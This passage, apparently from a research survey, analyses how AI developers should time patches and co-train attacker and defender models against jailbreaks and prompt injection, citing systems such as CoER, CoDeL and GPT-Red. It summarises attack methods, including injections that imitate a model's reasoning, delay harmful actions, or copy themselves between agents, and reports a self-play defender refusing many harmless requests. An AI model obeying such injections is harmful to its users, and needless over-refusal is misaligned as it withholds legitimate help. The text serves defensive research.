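The defender can instead reset at random, still once every ten days on average, so that the chance of a reset in the next hour is always the same. This timing is "memoryless", because the time since the last reset says nothing about the next one. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that even an attacker who learns the exact time of the last reset can then do no better than to attack at regular intervals. If those intervals last δ days and the defender resets at an average rate of r per day, the attacker controls the server for a share

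(1 − e^(−rδ)) / (rδ)

of the time. In the example, its best interval is about 5.3 days. It still controls the server 78% of the time, but it pays nearly twice as often, and its benefit drops to 0.59. A hybrid that waits for a fixed period after each reset, and then for a random one, did better still for the defender in their experiments.

Random intervals between resets are only worthwhile against attackers who learn the timing. If neither side gets any feedback, moving at regular intervals from a random starting point beats every other strategy that draws its intervals independently at the same average rate. Frequent resets can make either kind of attacker give up. If the defender resets at least once a day on average, an attacker who values the effort of a break-in at a day of control can't gain by attacking. The defender benefits only if it values the effort of a reset at much less than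 a day of control.

Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues (2012) applied the game to resetting passwords, rotating cryptographic keys and refreshing virtual machines. *FlipThem* (Laszka, Horvath and colleagues, 2014) extended it to several resources, because real systems seldom have just one. The game suits resets well because a reset removes any intruder. A patch for a language model may leave the attack working, and even a good patch doesn't stop other kinds of attack. For AI systems, the lesson about timing therefore applies best to things a developer can replace outright, such as an agent's access keys. It also gives some support to updating filters at irregular, unannounced times, since attackers can easily see when a new model comes out.

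### The faster player follows

How often each player updates also affects which one has to anticipate the other. In the Stackelberg games described earlier, the defender always commits first. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) shows that the player who updates less often leads and the other follows.

Their example is a spam filter. If the filter stays the same for months, spammers have time to find the emails that best evade it, so the filter's designer has to anticipate them. If the filter instead retrains every couple of hours while spammers change their emails once a week, the clicks a spammer gets that week depend almost entirely on how the filter reacts to the new emails. A rational spammer chooses emails with that reaction in mind, and so becomes the leader.

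In a zero-sum game, moving second is never worse than moving first. The developer with one monitor loses 5 if it must commit the monitor to one kind of attack first, but loses nothing if it can choose after seeing the attack. If both sides choose at random and can see only each other's probabilities, the developer gains nothing by moving second, because its expected loss is 10/3 in either order.

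Outside zero-sum games, both sides can gain when the defender follows. Zrnic and colleagues analyse a program that predicts an outcome from people's data while those people shift their data to get a more favourable prediction. When people can shift their data by up to 2 units, the program's avoidable error is 0.40 if it leads and 0.25 if it follows. The people's gain also rises from 0.40 to 0.50 when the program follows. In that case they shift their data by only 1 unit, because a larger shift would make the program rely less on that data.

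The attacker who stays under a patching threshold holds back for much the same reason, but in that case the restraint hurts the defender, because the defender tolerates up to 50 successes per family in every cycle. A follower benefits from its speed only if it responds well.

The theorem applies only when one side is so much faster that it nearly finishes adapting between the other's moves, so it doesn't cover sides that move at similar speeds. Someone who rewrites prompts by hand can try dozens in the time it takes to retrain a model, so the developer leads when it defends by retraining. If the developer instead updates a filter every hour, it may be able to follow a criminal group that changes its methods once a month.

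### Waiting on purpose

A defender that reacts immediately gives attackers a reason to mislead it. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022) show in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* that deliberately delaying the reaction removes most of this incentive.

Their attacker cares about the future, but less with each round. A payoff t rounds away counts for γᵗ of its value, where γ is below 1, perhaps because the attacker may be gone by then. If the defender ignores everything from the last D rounds, today's behaviour can change only payoffs that lie at least D rounds ahead. With payoffs between 0 and 1, these are worth at most γᴰ/(1 − γ) in total, so the attacker won't give up more than that today to influence them. To bring this below a chosen amount ε, a sufficient delay is

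D = H × ln(H/ε), where H = 1/(1 − γ)

For an attacker with a 10% chance of leaving each round, H is 10. With ε = 0.1, the delay is 47 rounds.

In the security game, a delay in the defender's response can remove the patient thief's incentive to deceive. When the monitor watches for theft a third of the time, a thief who poses as a spammer gives up an expected 5 units in that round. If this fools the defender into keeping that rate instead of watching for theft two thirds of the time, the thief gains an extra 3.33 units in every later attack. If one such round is enough to fool the defender and γ = 0.9, the deception benefits the thief when the defender reacts immediately, but no longer does once the delay reaches about 18 rounds.

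The defender must still tolerate small deceptions, because an attacker who is nearly indifferent between two targets loses almost nothing by lying. For security games with n targets, Haghtalab and colleagues give an algorithm that tolerates such errors and processes its observations in batches. Its regret is of order n(ln T + H), up to logarithmic factors, so it hardly grows with the length of the campaign. Another version works for a defender who doesn't know γ, but its regret bound is larger by a factor of ln T.

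Delaying every patch works badly. If the threshold defender postponed all patches until after the fifth cycle, no attacker would gain by holding back, but one who used family A throughout would collect 600 successes, more than in any other version of the example. A developer can instead repair proven flaws immediately, because an attacker can't fake a working exploit. It can still wait before reassigning its monitors based on what attackers seem to want, since an attacker might fake a preference for spam.

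### Releasing every update or saving them up

Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, study a related problem in which releasing a model changes the data it receives. They compare "greedy" deployment, where the developer releases the model after every small update, with "lazy" deployment, where the developer makes many updates on data from the current release before issuing the next.

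One test problem is to estimate an average that depends on the published estimate. The true average is 10 plus ε times the estimate, so ε measures how strongly a release shifts the data. With ε = 0.2, a developer who fully retrains before each release publishes 10, then 12, then 12.4, and soon settles at 12.5. With ε = 0.9, the estimates start at 10, 19 and 27.1 and rise towards 100, but don't get within 1% of it until the 44th release. At ε = 1 or above, the estimates never settle.

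In simulations, greedy deployment did better when releases shifted the data a little, and lazy deployment did better when they shifted it a lot. A test with a simulated bank, whose loan applicants adjust their data to its scoring model, showed the same pattern. Lazy deployment also needs fewer releases. Ignoring constant factors, greedy deployment needs on the order of 100 releases to bring the expected squared error down to 0.01, while a lazy schedule that collects more data before each successive release needs about ten.

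*Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) models data in which a share α follows an outside trend, unaffected by the release, and the rest reacts to the release. This resembles red-teaming, where some drift comes from product changes and some from attackers who respond to patches. Full retraining keeps up if the best model changes slowly. A larger α makes the feedback easier to handle, but whether it helps overall depends on the trend. In the paper's credit-scoring simulation, a larger outside share reduced regret when the outside data stayed fixed and increased it when they jumped randomly.

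Lee and Zrnic's guarantee for greedy deployment is much weaker than their guarantee for lazy deployment. If the ideal model moves by 1/√t at release t, the regret bound for a suitable lazy schedule grows as √T, while the greedy bound grows as T^1.5, which is faster than regret can grow. They don't know whether greedy deployment is really that much worse or whether a better proof would close the gap.

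These results apply only loosely to AI security. They assume that a small change in the model causes a small change in the data, but one new filter can make attackers abandon a technique. The methods also aim for a stable model, meaning one that its developer has no reason to retrain on the data collected after deploying it. Attackers may still succeed often against such a model.

The running example gives a more direct reason to bundle fixes. A single release after 400 attempts that closes all four families limits the attacker to 270 successes, the same as four separate releases at intervals of 200. If the red team can find all four families within the first cycle, a single release at that point cuts the total to 160. Bundling therefore works well when the red team has searched widely before the release.

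### Does patching use up the flaws?

Every patch closes a known hole, but if the supply of unknown ones is practically endless, attackers will find others. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla doubted that years of patching had made ordinary software noticeably safer. If searchers are equally likely to find any of a program's remaining flaws next, discoveries should slow exponentially as fewer flaws remain. Rescorla concluded that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery over long periods, which would mean that the number of remaining flaws was hardly falling.

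Later evidence mostly points the other way. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter found that OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers take particular care over security, became more secure over seven and a half years and fifteen versions. Of the flaws reported in that time, 62% were already present at the start of that period, and there was strong statistical evidence that the rate at which these older flaws were reported fell. But the decline was slow. Ozment had estimated a faster one in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), and later added a note that depletion starts later and proceeds more slowly.

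*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues) extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. Both programs became more secure, although today's developers do not necessarily write safer code. Much of the improvement probably comes from people removing flaws in old code that stays in place.

Retraining can change a language model's behaviour everywhere, including where earlier patches worked, so little in the model corresponds to old code. The software evidence transfers better to the parts around the model that stay the same, such as the rules on what an agent may do without asking. Nobody has shown that the pool of attacks that work on the model itself shrinks from release to release. GPT-Red's falling success rate is consistent with a shrinking pool, but also with a defender that has learned to resist this one attacker's usual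 methods.

### How often others find the same flaw

The benefit of a patch also depends on whether anyone else would have found the flaw. Rescorla compared a finder who tells the developer with one who keeps quiet. Publishing a fix tells attackers about the flaw, and they use it against everyone who hasn't installed the fix yet. Let C_pub be the damage from those attacks, C_priv the extra damage if an attacker finds the flaw first and uses it in secret, and p the chance that an attacker rediscovers a flaw the finder kept quiet about. Telling the developer reduces the expected damage only if

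p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

In a 2004 email discussion, Rescorla called how often flaws are rediscovered an open question. Herr, Schneier and Morris, in *Taking Stock* (2017), examined more than 4,300 flaws and found that 15% to 20% had at least two independent discoverers within a year. For Android, the figure was 13.9% within 60 days. Ablon and Bogart, in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), studied a private stock of unpublished exploits and estimated that outsiders find only 5.7% of the underlying flaws a year. The owners of such a stock presumably prefer flaws that are hard to find, which may explain much of the difference.

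At a rediscovery rate of 20%, Rescorla's condition holds only if secret attacks do more than four times as much damage as the attacks that follow publication. At 5.7%, they must do more than 16 times as much. The condition is far easier to meet for an AI system that runs on its developer's own servers, because a patch reaches every user at once. C_pub is then close to zero, so almost any chance of rediscovery justifies the fix. The condition remains hard to meet for models that people download and run themselves, and for attacks that also work on other companies' models.

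These rates also give a rough idea of the risk of waiting for a scheduled release. If outsiders find 20% of flaws within a year, at a steady pace, the chance that they find a particular one during a two-week wait is about 0.9%. At the Android rate, it is about 3.4%. A short wait for proper testing is therefore usually reasonable for a flaw that only the red team knows, but not for an attack that outsiders already use.

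No comparable figures exist for jailbreaks or prompt injections. Automated search may be making rediscovery more common everywhere. For example, OpenAI's flaw-finding tool Codex Security independently identified vulnerable patterns that matched four of the six flaws fixed in a 2026 release of dnsmasq, a widely used networking program.

### Fast patches for AI systems

*Rapid Response* (Peng et al., 2024) tested how well a developer can block jailbreaks after seeing very few examples. Given one example of each jailbreaking strategy, the best method used a language model to write many similar attacks, then trained an input filter on them. The success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for attacks using the same strategies and by more than 15 for a set of unfamiliar variants, which shows that a filter can block more than the exact attack that was reported. But the models are now old and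 the test used known strategies, so it doesn't show how long such a filter would hold up against people trying to get around it.

Developers soon adopted the idea. When Anthropic tightened the safeguards on its models in May 2025, it described the same method of generating imitations of a newly discovered jailbreak and training a new classifier on them. OpenAI followed a similar pattern when it repaired its Atlas browser agent, but it also retrained the agent itself. OpenAI expects that prompt injection, like online scams, will never be fully solved, so it treats that update as one round of a continuing process.

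Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes continuously running a set of adaptive attacks against past, current and future versions of the model. Some defences that looked strong against fixed attacks failed once the attacks adapted to them. Continuous testing lets a developer keep learning about weaknesses between releases, even if it retrains the model slowly. But neither Google nor OpenAI has compared patching schedules, so we can't tell from their accounts whether faster releases would have prevented more attacks.

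Testing each new version before release can keep fast releases from causing too much over-refusal. A 2026 talk by Rajesh Khanna Bolloju, listed by the security conference organizer SecWest, describes a filter that automated attackers test continuously. Confirmed failures and wrongly blocked harmless prompts go into the training data. The new version ships only if it still catches enough attacks and its false alarms stay within a set limit.

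Such a gate needs a lot of data to detect small changes. Detecting a rise in wrongful refusals from 1% to 1.5% takes about 7,750 harmless prompts for each version, by the same formula as before, though fewer may be enough if both versions answer the same prompts. If the gate compares each version only with the previous one and misses increases of 0.2 percentage points, weekly releases could raise the wrongful refusal rate by about ten points in a year. A fixed limit on the total increase prevents this.

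### What the NIST proof establishes

In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a mathematical proof in support of continuous monitoring and updating. According to the announcement, the proof shows that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. The argument comes from *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), which adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

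The proof assumes a system that accepts prompts of any length, a policy that blocks infinitely many of them, and a checker that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a valid proof. It then runs as follows:

1. Pick a large number n and consider the statement "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n bits".
2. This is true of infinitely many blocked prompts, because there are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer.
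3. Write a program that searches through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts such a statement for some x, and then outputs x.
4. This program needs only about log₂ n bits to store n, plus a fixed amount, so for large n it is much shorter than n bits.
5. If it ever finished, a short program would have output a prompt that no short program can output. So the checker can never verify the statement for any x.

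Vassilev gives a second version for systems with a limit on prompt length.

The proof shows that there are truths about prompts that no checker can verify. But the unverifiable statement is about the length of computer programs, which a filter doesn't need to know to decide whether a prompt is harmful. The policy also already blocks the prompts in the proof. A policy that blocks everything satisfies the theorem's premises, yet no attack can get past it. The theorem therefore doesn't show that some prompt will always get through. That claim needs a further argument, which must at least require the system to remain useful.

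The claim may well be true, but the better evidence for it is practical, such as the near-perfect success of prompt attacks on AI agents in a large public contest that Vassilev cites. The advice NIST draws from the work is also sound without the theorem: defenders should keep red teams searching, update the guardrails as the teams find new attacks, and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

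Vassilev's practical aim is to make new exploits cost more than attackers can afford. How often defenders patch affects this aim, because attackers earn more from an exploit the longer it goes unpatched. The proof itself has no bearing on how often to patch, because neither version of the theorem includes times, costs or rates of discovery.

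## Training attacker and defender together

In co-training, a developer trains an attacking model and a defending model against each other. It is an extreme form of frequent patching, because the defender can change after every batch of attacks instead of every few weeks. The training happens before release, so a bad update doesn't reach any users. The developer wants the finished defender to have already faced most of the attacks that outsiders would try.

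### One round of training

Self-RedTeam, in which one language model plays both sides, shows the basic steps. As Liu and colleagues describe it, a round runs as follows:

1. A program draws a request from a set of 26,000, half of them harmful and half harmless.
2. The attacker rewrites the request. It disguises a harmful one and makes a harmless one look suspicious.
3. The defender answers without seeing the attacker's reasoning.
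4. A judge, which is another language model, decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the defender refused.
5. A program turns these labels into rewards, and reinforcement learning makes the choices that earned high rewards more likely.

The attacker loses reward if its rewriting turns a harmful request into a harmless one, or the reverse.

When the defender is an agent that uses tools, the attacker puts the attack in something the agent reads, and an ordinary program can often judge the outcome. *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses one program to check whether the attack succeeded and another to check whether the agent finished the user's task. The attacker can inject text several times during a task and revise each injection based on what the agent has just done. The defender gets a reward of 1 for finishing the task safely, −0.2 for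 failing it, and −1 if the attack succeeds, even if it also finishes the task.

Both sides learn to satisfy the judge, so they also learn to exploit its mistakes. Paulus and colleagues argue that language models are poor at scoring a single answer but better at choosing between two. Their system, AdvGame, therefore has the judge compare pairs. In these comparisons, an attack that changes the meaning of the original request never beats one that keeps it.

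### One model, two models or no training

The main systems differ in which opponents the attacker faces and in what changes after a round. One of them, CoDeL (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026, *CODEL*), protects agents against prompt injection, as CoER does.

| System | What the attacker works against | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | The current version of the same model | One shared model |
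| AdvGame | A running average of the defender's versions | Two models, at the same time |
| MAGIC and AdvGRPO | The latest defender | Two models, in turn |
| CoER | Current and past defenders | Two models, at the same time |
| CoDeL | The latest defender | The defender, and the attacker's record of what worked |
| GPT-Red | Many different defenders | The attacker and the defenders, at the same time |
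| RvB | The latest version of the software | The software's source code |

Using one model as both attacker and defender saves memory, but Paulus and colleagues object that a model that can write harmful attacks on request is unsafe to release. Liu and colleagues consider this risk minimal because the developer can keep the attacker's instructions private. That is less reassuring for a model that anyone can download, since users can write their own instructions. Sharing a model also affects the attacker, which sometimes refused to write harmful attacks. Liu and colleagues welcome this as a safety feature, but the defender has less to learn from when the attacker refuses.

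Training the two models in turn gives each a fixed opponent for a while, which makes learning simpler. OpenAI did something similar by hand when it trained an attacker against its Atlas browser agent and then retrained the agent. But each side may learn only the weaknesses of its current opponent. In Wallace and colleagues' experiments, attackers trained against a fixed defender became good at beating that defender but did worse against others.

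RvB repairs source code instead of training a model, so developers can read and undo each change, which is much harder with changes to a model's weights. The approach is better suited to fixing flaws in the software around a model than to correcting the model's own tendency to obey hidden instructions.

Safety training for chat may not carry over to agents. Zhang and colleagues tested a MAGIC model on their tool-using tasks, and it completed only 25% of them when nobody attacked it. The attacker still succeeded in 19% of the adaptive tests. They didn't test the same model before its MAGIC training, so the low completion rate may have little to do with MAGIC.

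### Is a moving attacker a better teacher?

Liu and colleagues trained one defender on a fixed set of attacks and another by self-play, against attacks it generated itself. They also trained both on ordinary conversation.

| | Fixed attacks | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, WildGuardTest | 25.1% | 13.8% |
| Successful attacks, WildJailbreak | 43.2% | 24.0% |
| Successful attacks, "Do Anything Now" prompts | 45.2% | 39.6% |
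| Suspicious-looking harmless requests answered | 89.4% | 80.6% |

The self-play defender did better in the first three rows, but in the last it refused almost twice as many harmless requests. Some of its apparent robustness may therefore be greater caution. In a version without private reasoning, the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks fell to 6.2%, but the model answered only 47% of the harmless requests.

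During training, the defender with fixed attacks soon gave almost no harmful answers to the attacks in its training set, and it did better on them than the self-play defender. But it had learned those particular attacks, and the benchmarks contained others.

### Why learning can go in circles

Training against an opponent that keeps changing also creates a problem that training against fixed attacks doesn't. In the earlier example, a developer has one monitor that can watch for either data theft or spam. At equilibrium, the monitor watches for theft two thirds of the time, and the attacker attempts theft one third of the time.

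Suppose the attacker attempts theft half the time. The defender learns to watch for theft more often. Once it watches for theft more than two thirds of the time, spam does more expected harm than theft, so the attacker shifts to spam. When theft falls below a third of attacks, the defender starts watching for spam instead. Theft then becomes attractive again, and both sides keep making sensible adjustments without settling.

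In this example, the distance from equilibrium can even grow. Suppose that at each step, each side changes its probability by 0.01 times the difference in expected harm between its two options. If both sides update at the same time, a full circle takes about 42 steps and ends about 60% further from equilibrium than it began. If they take turns, the circle stays the same size.

Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras proved in 2018 that this problem affects a large class of standard learning rules, including the kind of weight updates that Exp3 uses. In zero-sum games where the equilibrium mixes all the options, an idealized version of these rules with infinitely small steps keeps returning close to where it started, from almost every starting point. Each side's average choices over time do approach equilibrium, but a developer who stops training releases the latest version of the defender,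 not the average.

Language models are far more complicated than this game. Most of these systems also penalise a model for moving away from its starting point, and a strong enough penalty can damp the circling. Still, if attack success rises and falls during training, both sides could be improving or they could be returning to old strategies.

Wallace and colleagues checked this by saving versions of the attacker and defender during a training run and testing them against each other. Later attackers did better than earlier ones against nearly every saved defender. If the two sides had been cycling through the same strategies, some early attackers should have regained their advantage against late defenders. The test covered one type of task, in which a message tries to override higher-priority instructions.

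### Training against past opponents

A player can train against an average of its opponent's past choices, since the average settles even when the latest choices don't. In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player makes the best response to all the opponent's past choices. Julia Robinson proved the same year that the averages approach an equilibrium in any zero-sum game with finitely many options, though this can take a very long time.

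The double oracle method, from McMahan, Gordon and Blum in 2003, reaches an equilibrium through a growing list of strategies:

1. Start with a few strategies for each side.
2. Calculate the equilibrium of the game with only those strategies.
3. Find each side's best response to the other's equilibrium mix, out of all possible strategies.
4. Add any response that improves on the current result, and return to step 2. Stop when there is none.

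In the monitor game, the defender's list might start with watching for theft and the attacker's with attempting theft. The attacker adds spam, and the defender then adds watching for spam. The next calculation gives the mix of two thirds and one third, which neither side can improve on.

Nobody can list all of a language model's strategies or find an exact best response. Lanctot and colleagues' policy-space response oracles (2017) replace each strategy with a trained model and use reinforcement learning to find a good response. Each added model requires a new training run, and calculating the mix of models each side plays requires matches between every attacker and every defender.

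Systems for language models use simpler versions of this idea. AdvGame generates its training examples with a running average of each model's weights, and Paulus and colleagues report that this made training considerably more stable. Weight averaging is only loosely related to fictitious play, because averaging the weights of ten attackers produces one blended attacker, not a random choice among the ten. ARLAS trains its defender against past attackers but trains its attacker against only the latest defender.

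CoER trains the attacker and the defender against past opponents as well as current ones. Of the matches that involve an attack, 40% are between the current models, 25% put the current defender against an old attacker, 25% put the current attacker against an old defender, and 10% use fixed attacks. Each side's pool holds four old versions, chosen at random with a preference for those that earned high rewards. Zhang and colleagues borrow the pool from the earlier methods but skip the equilibrium calculation.

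They also tested what the pool adds, before any further training:

| Past opponents for | Successful attacks on the defender | Tasks completed safely | Attacker's success against the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 28.5% | 51.7% | 57.4% |
| Defender only | 28.0% | 52.2% | 58.2% |
| Attacker only | 27.6% | 52.7% | 63.1% |
| Both sides | 26.4% | 54.1% | 65.7% |

The pool clearly produced a stronger attacker but helped the defender only a little. Successful attacks fell by 25 out of 1,187 cases between the first and last rows. Zhang and colleagues trained each version only once, so luck in training could explain the difference. Training against past opponents seems to help an attacker handle different defenders more than it helps a defender keep resisting old attacks.

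### How much of CoER's gain comes from co-training?

CoER's headline result is a fall in attack success from 41.3% to 0.2%. Co-training accounts for less than half of this.

| Training | Successful attacks | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on fixed attacks | 31.0% | 46.7% |
| Co-training without past opponents | 28.1% | 52.9% |
| Co-training with past opponents | 25.8% | 54.8% |
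| The same, followed by imitation | 0.2% | 76.2% |

In the last step, Zhang and colleagues had two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, carry out tasks while the saved attackers tried to hijack the models. They kept runs in which the stronger model finished the task safely, added some without an attack, and trained the defender to imitate all 5,760 runs.

A defender that had never co-trained reached 15.0% after imitating runs recorded under fixed attacks, which is better than co-training achieved alone. It reached 6.0% after imitating runs recorded under the co-trained attackers. The co-trained defender reached 9.0% with the first set of runs and 0.3% with the second. Co-training therefore helped both by preparing the defender and by supplying attacks for the demonstrations.

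The attacker in all these tests came out of CoER's own training, which favours a defender trained against similar attackers. In a separate benchmark, GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, wrote the attacks. They succeeded in 37.4% of cases against the original model, 15.8% after co-training and 14.1% after imitation, so co-training accounted for nearly all the reduction. The imitation step, which had seemed to remove almost every remaining weakness in the earlier tests, made little difference to attack success here, though it raised the share of tasks completed safely from 70.4% to 77.1%.

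In another test, Zhang and colleagues froze the finished defender and kept training one of the co-trained attackers against it, but the attacker's success rate never rose above 0.6%. The attacker kept using its old methods, and more training did not lead it to whatever GPT-5.4 was doing to reach 14.1% with at most one revision per case.

### CoDeL: freezing one side at a time

CoDeL keeps its attacker's weights fixed. For each task, a search program builds a tree of choices about when to inject, which method to use and what to write. A language model proposes the methods and the text. The defender then trains on the attacks that succeeded.

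The search favours attacks that the defender notices late. Yang and colleagues found these attacks especially hard to stop. They rewrote 48 standard injections, keeping the same goals, so that the agent would carry on normally for several steps before doing anything harmful. The success rate rose from 6% to 21% against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, and from 8% to 54% against a filter called TSGuard.

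To separate the two sides' contributions, they repeated the training with one side frozen.

| | Attack success at the start | Attack success later |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides learn | 29.4% | 3.2% in the tenth round |
| Fixed attacks, defender learns | 40.4% | 4.5% within three rounds, 0% at the end |
| Defender frozen, attacker learns | 27.3% | 66.2% at the end |

The attacker more than doubled its success rate against the frozen defender, so the search finds better attacks. Without the reward for late detection, its success rate levelled off at about 51%.

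The defender trained against a changing attacker did better in the final evaluation on AgentDojo, the benchmark that supplied the fixed attacks. It failed 4.2% of the time, compared with 9.7% for the defender in the second row, which trained on the fixed attacks. It also completed more tasks while under attack, 83% compared with 76%, so its lower failure rate didn't come from abandoning tasks. Attack success fell fastest in the second row and reached zero, but a defender can learn little more from a fixed set of attacks once it resists nearly all of them.

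The fall to 3.2% in the first row is harder to interpret because both the attacker and the defender were changing. The search picks its next branch with a form of the upper-confidence rule, and its counts carry over undiscounted from round to round. Successes against old defenders therefore still influence its choices, the same weakness that makes UCB1 slow to react to a patch, so some of the fall may come from the search adapting too slowly. In CoER's training, by contrast, attack success rose from 29% in the first quarter of the run to 40% in the last, even though that defender had also become much harder to attack.

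CoDeL's defender failed 8.1% and 12.4% of the time against two sets of adaptive attacks that were not part of its training, compared with 18.9% and 17.5% for Meta-SecAlign. These rates are clearly lower, but they are two to four times what would be expected from the last round of training. As with CoER, much of the improvement came from imitation. An initial round of imitation, before any reinforcement learning, cut attack success on AgentDojo from 36.4% to 14.4%.

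### GPT-Red and its many defenders

OpenAI's GPT-Red, announced in July 2026, uses co-training on a far larger scale. The attacker can test and revise an injection during training, but only the final version counts.

To keep the attacker from settling on a few tricks, Wallace and colleagues trained it against many defenders. In one experiment, an early version of the attacker faced nine frozen models. Attacks it had found for one model often failed against the other eight, which suggests that it had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses. In smaller experiments, they compared ways of training a defender. The defender that trained against a learning attacker improved fastest and ended up more robust than those that trained against frozen attackers.

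By the end of training, GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios in a copy of a 2025 prompt injection contest, while human red-teamers had done so in 13%, according to OpenAI. Part of this gap comes from being able to test attacks on the target. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the humans when it had to write its attack without querying the target, and did much better when it could query it.

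OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol. On the company's hardest benchmark for direct injections, where the attack is in a message to the model itself, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one sixth as often as the best production model from four months earlier. One class of attacks imitates the model's private reasoning, so that the model mistakes the attacker's text for its own thoughts. These attacks worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time and now work less than 10% of the time. OpenAI found no loss of general ability and says the gains did not come from refusing legitimate requests.

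GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, or one in 2,000. An attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts with attacks of that quality would still have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

### What the 0.05% leaves out

GPT-Red's training had ended before OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6. It could still revise an attack after seeing a response, but it no longer learned from one task to the next. GPT-5.6 was therefore trained much like the CoDeL defender that faced fixed attacks, though against a far more resourceful attacker. The CoDeL defender's failure rate also fell almost to zero on the attacks it trained against, but was much higher in the final evaluation.

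GPT-5.6 also failed more often in OpenAI's other tests. Besides the stronger half of a set of GPT-Red's indirect injections, Wallace and colleagues kept several sets of tasks and all agentic coding out of training. Across these tests, GPT-5.6 failed to resist between 11% and just under 50% of attacks. The tests are deliberately hard, and grading errors keep any model from a perfect score. The results still suggest that the 0.05% failure rate depends heavily on GPT-5.6's familiarity with GPT-Red's direct injections.

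The evidence on human attackers is more encouraging but limited. GPT-5.6 resisted every attack in a set that people had written for the 2025 contest, but those people were attacking older models and had no chance to adapt to this one. OpenAI would have to train a new attacker against GPT-5.6 from a different starting point, or give skilled people time to study the model, to find out what a new attacker could do.

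OpenAI has kept using GPT-Red since July, and it has found a kind of attack that success rates on single tasks don't capture. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red had produced prompt injections that copy themselves (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). In simulations, agents that read such an injection copied it into their own emails and files, where other agents could read it. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulations and plans to train future models to resist these injections. If an attack spreads, even a low success rate may be too high. For example, if each hijacked agent passes the injection to 100 others and 2% of them are hijacked, each hijacking leads to two more.

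## Measuring progress when both sides change

GPT-Red succeeded less often against each new OpenAI model, and attack success also fell from round to round in CoDeL's training. A fall like this can have at least four causes. The defence may have improved, the attacker may have become weaker, or the judge's standard may have changed. The developer may also have trained the defender on the test, so that the test is no longer a valid measure of progress.

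A measured success rate depends on all of these things. If several of them change between two measurements, comparing the two rates can't show how much each change contributed, however many attempts were made. Statisticians call this an identification problem, and solving it takes a different test.

Of the possible causes of a change in the measured success rate, a new judge is the easiest to overlook, and it matters most when attacks rarely succeed. Suppose 2% of attacks truly succeed, and the judge labels 90% of them correctly but also mislabels 3% of the failures as successes. The measured rate is 0.90 × 2% + 0.03 × 98%, or about 4.7%. If a new judge also labels 90% of the successes correctly but mislabels only 1% of the failures, the measured rate drops to 2.8%, although the system is as safe as before. A developer who has stored the old transcripts can avoid this misleading comparison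 by rescoring them with the new judge.

### Snapshots and the cross-table

A developer can separate the attacker's progress from the defender's by storing frozen snapshots of both and testing them against each other. The success rates in this example are invented. The new attacker was trained from scratch against defender 3.

| Invented success rates | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
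| Attacker 1 | 60% | 25% | 5% |
| Attacker 2 | 65% | 40% | 12% |
| Attacker 3 | 55% | 45% | 20% |
| New attacker | 50% | 48% | 55% |

If a developer tests each defender only against the attacker from the same period, the developer sees only the diagonal, where the attacker's success rate falls from 60% to 40% to 20%. But the new attacker beats defender 3 more than half the time, and it beats defender 1 no more often than that. The updates have made the defender more resistant to one line of attackers, but no more resistant to the new one.

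Each row holds the attacker fixed and shows how the patches affected that attacker. The first row exaggerates progress because the developer made the patches in response to attacker 1 and its successors. Each column holds the defender fixed and shows how the attackers changed. Tava measured how much the attackers had learned this way, by scoring all of them against the original defender. During training, the defender was changing too, so the attackers' successes reflected both sides' learning.

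Even with the full table, the credit given to the better defence depends on which side is swapped first, so a careful report gives the figures for both orders. Between the first and last entries on the diagonal, the success rate falls by 40 points, from 60% to 20%. If we swap in defender 3 first, the better defence lowers the rate from 60% to 5%, a drop of 55 points. If we swap in attacker 3 first, the rate goes to 55%, and the better defence then lowers it to 20%, a drop of only 35 points.

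Testing every attacker version against every defender version mostly takes computation. With 200 attempts per cell, each rate has a margin of error of up to seven percentage points, and the twelve cells take 2,400 attempts. Ten versions on each side would take 20,000. The developer also has to store each defender's filters, instructions and tools along with the model, because they were all part of the system that people attacked. Outsiders often can't run these tests, because a developer can withdraw an old model at any time.

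The table covers only attackers that somebody has built. Condensing it into one rating per version, as in chess, would also lose information, because a single rating can't show which opponents a version beats. In the monitor game, for example, each choice of what to watch beats one attack and loses to the other.

### Replaying old attacks

A regression suite is a collection of old attacks that the developer replays after every release. Replaying them takes little effort because it needs no attacker, and it is the most direct way to notice that a patched attack works again. The suite can't detect new attacks, and a defender may block the stored wording while a close variant still works.

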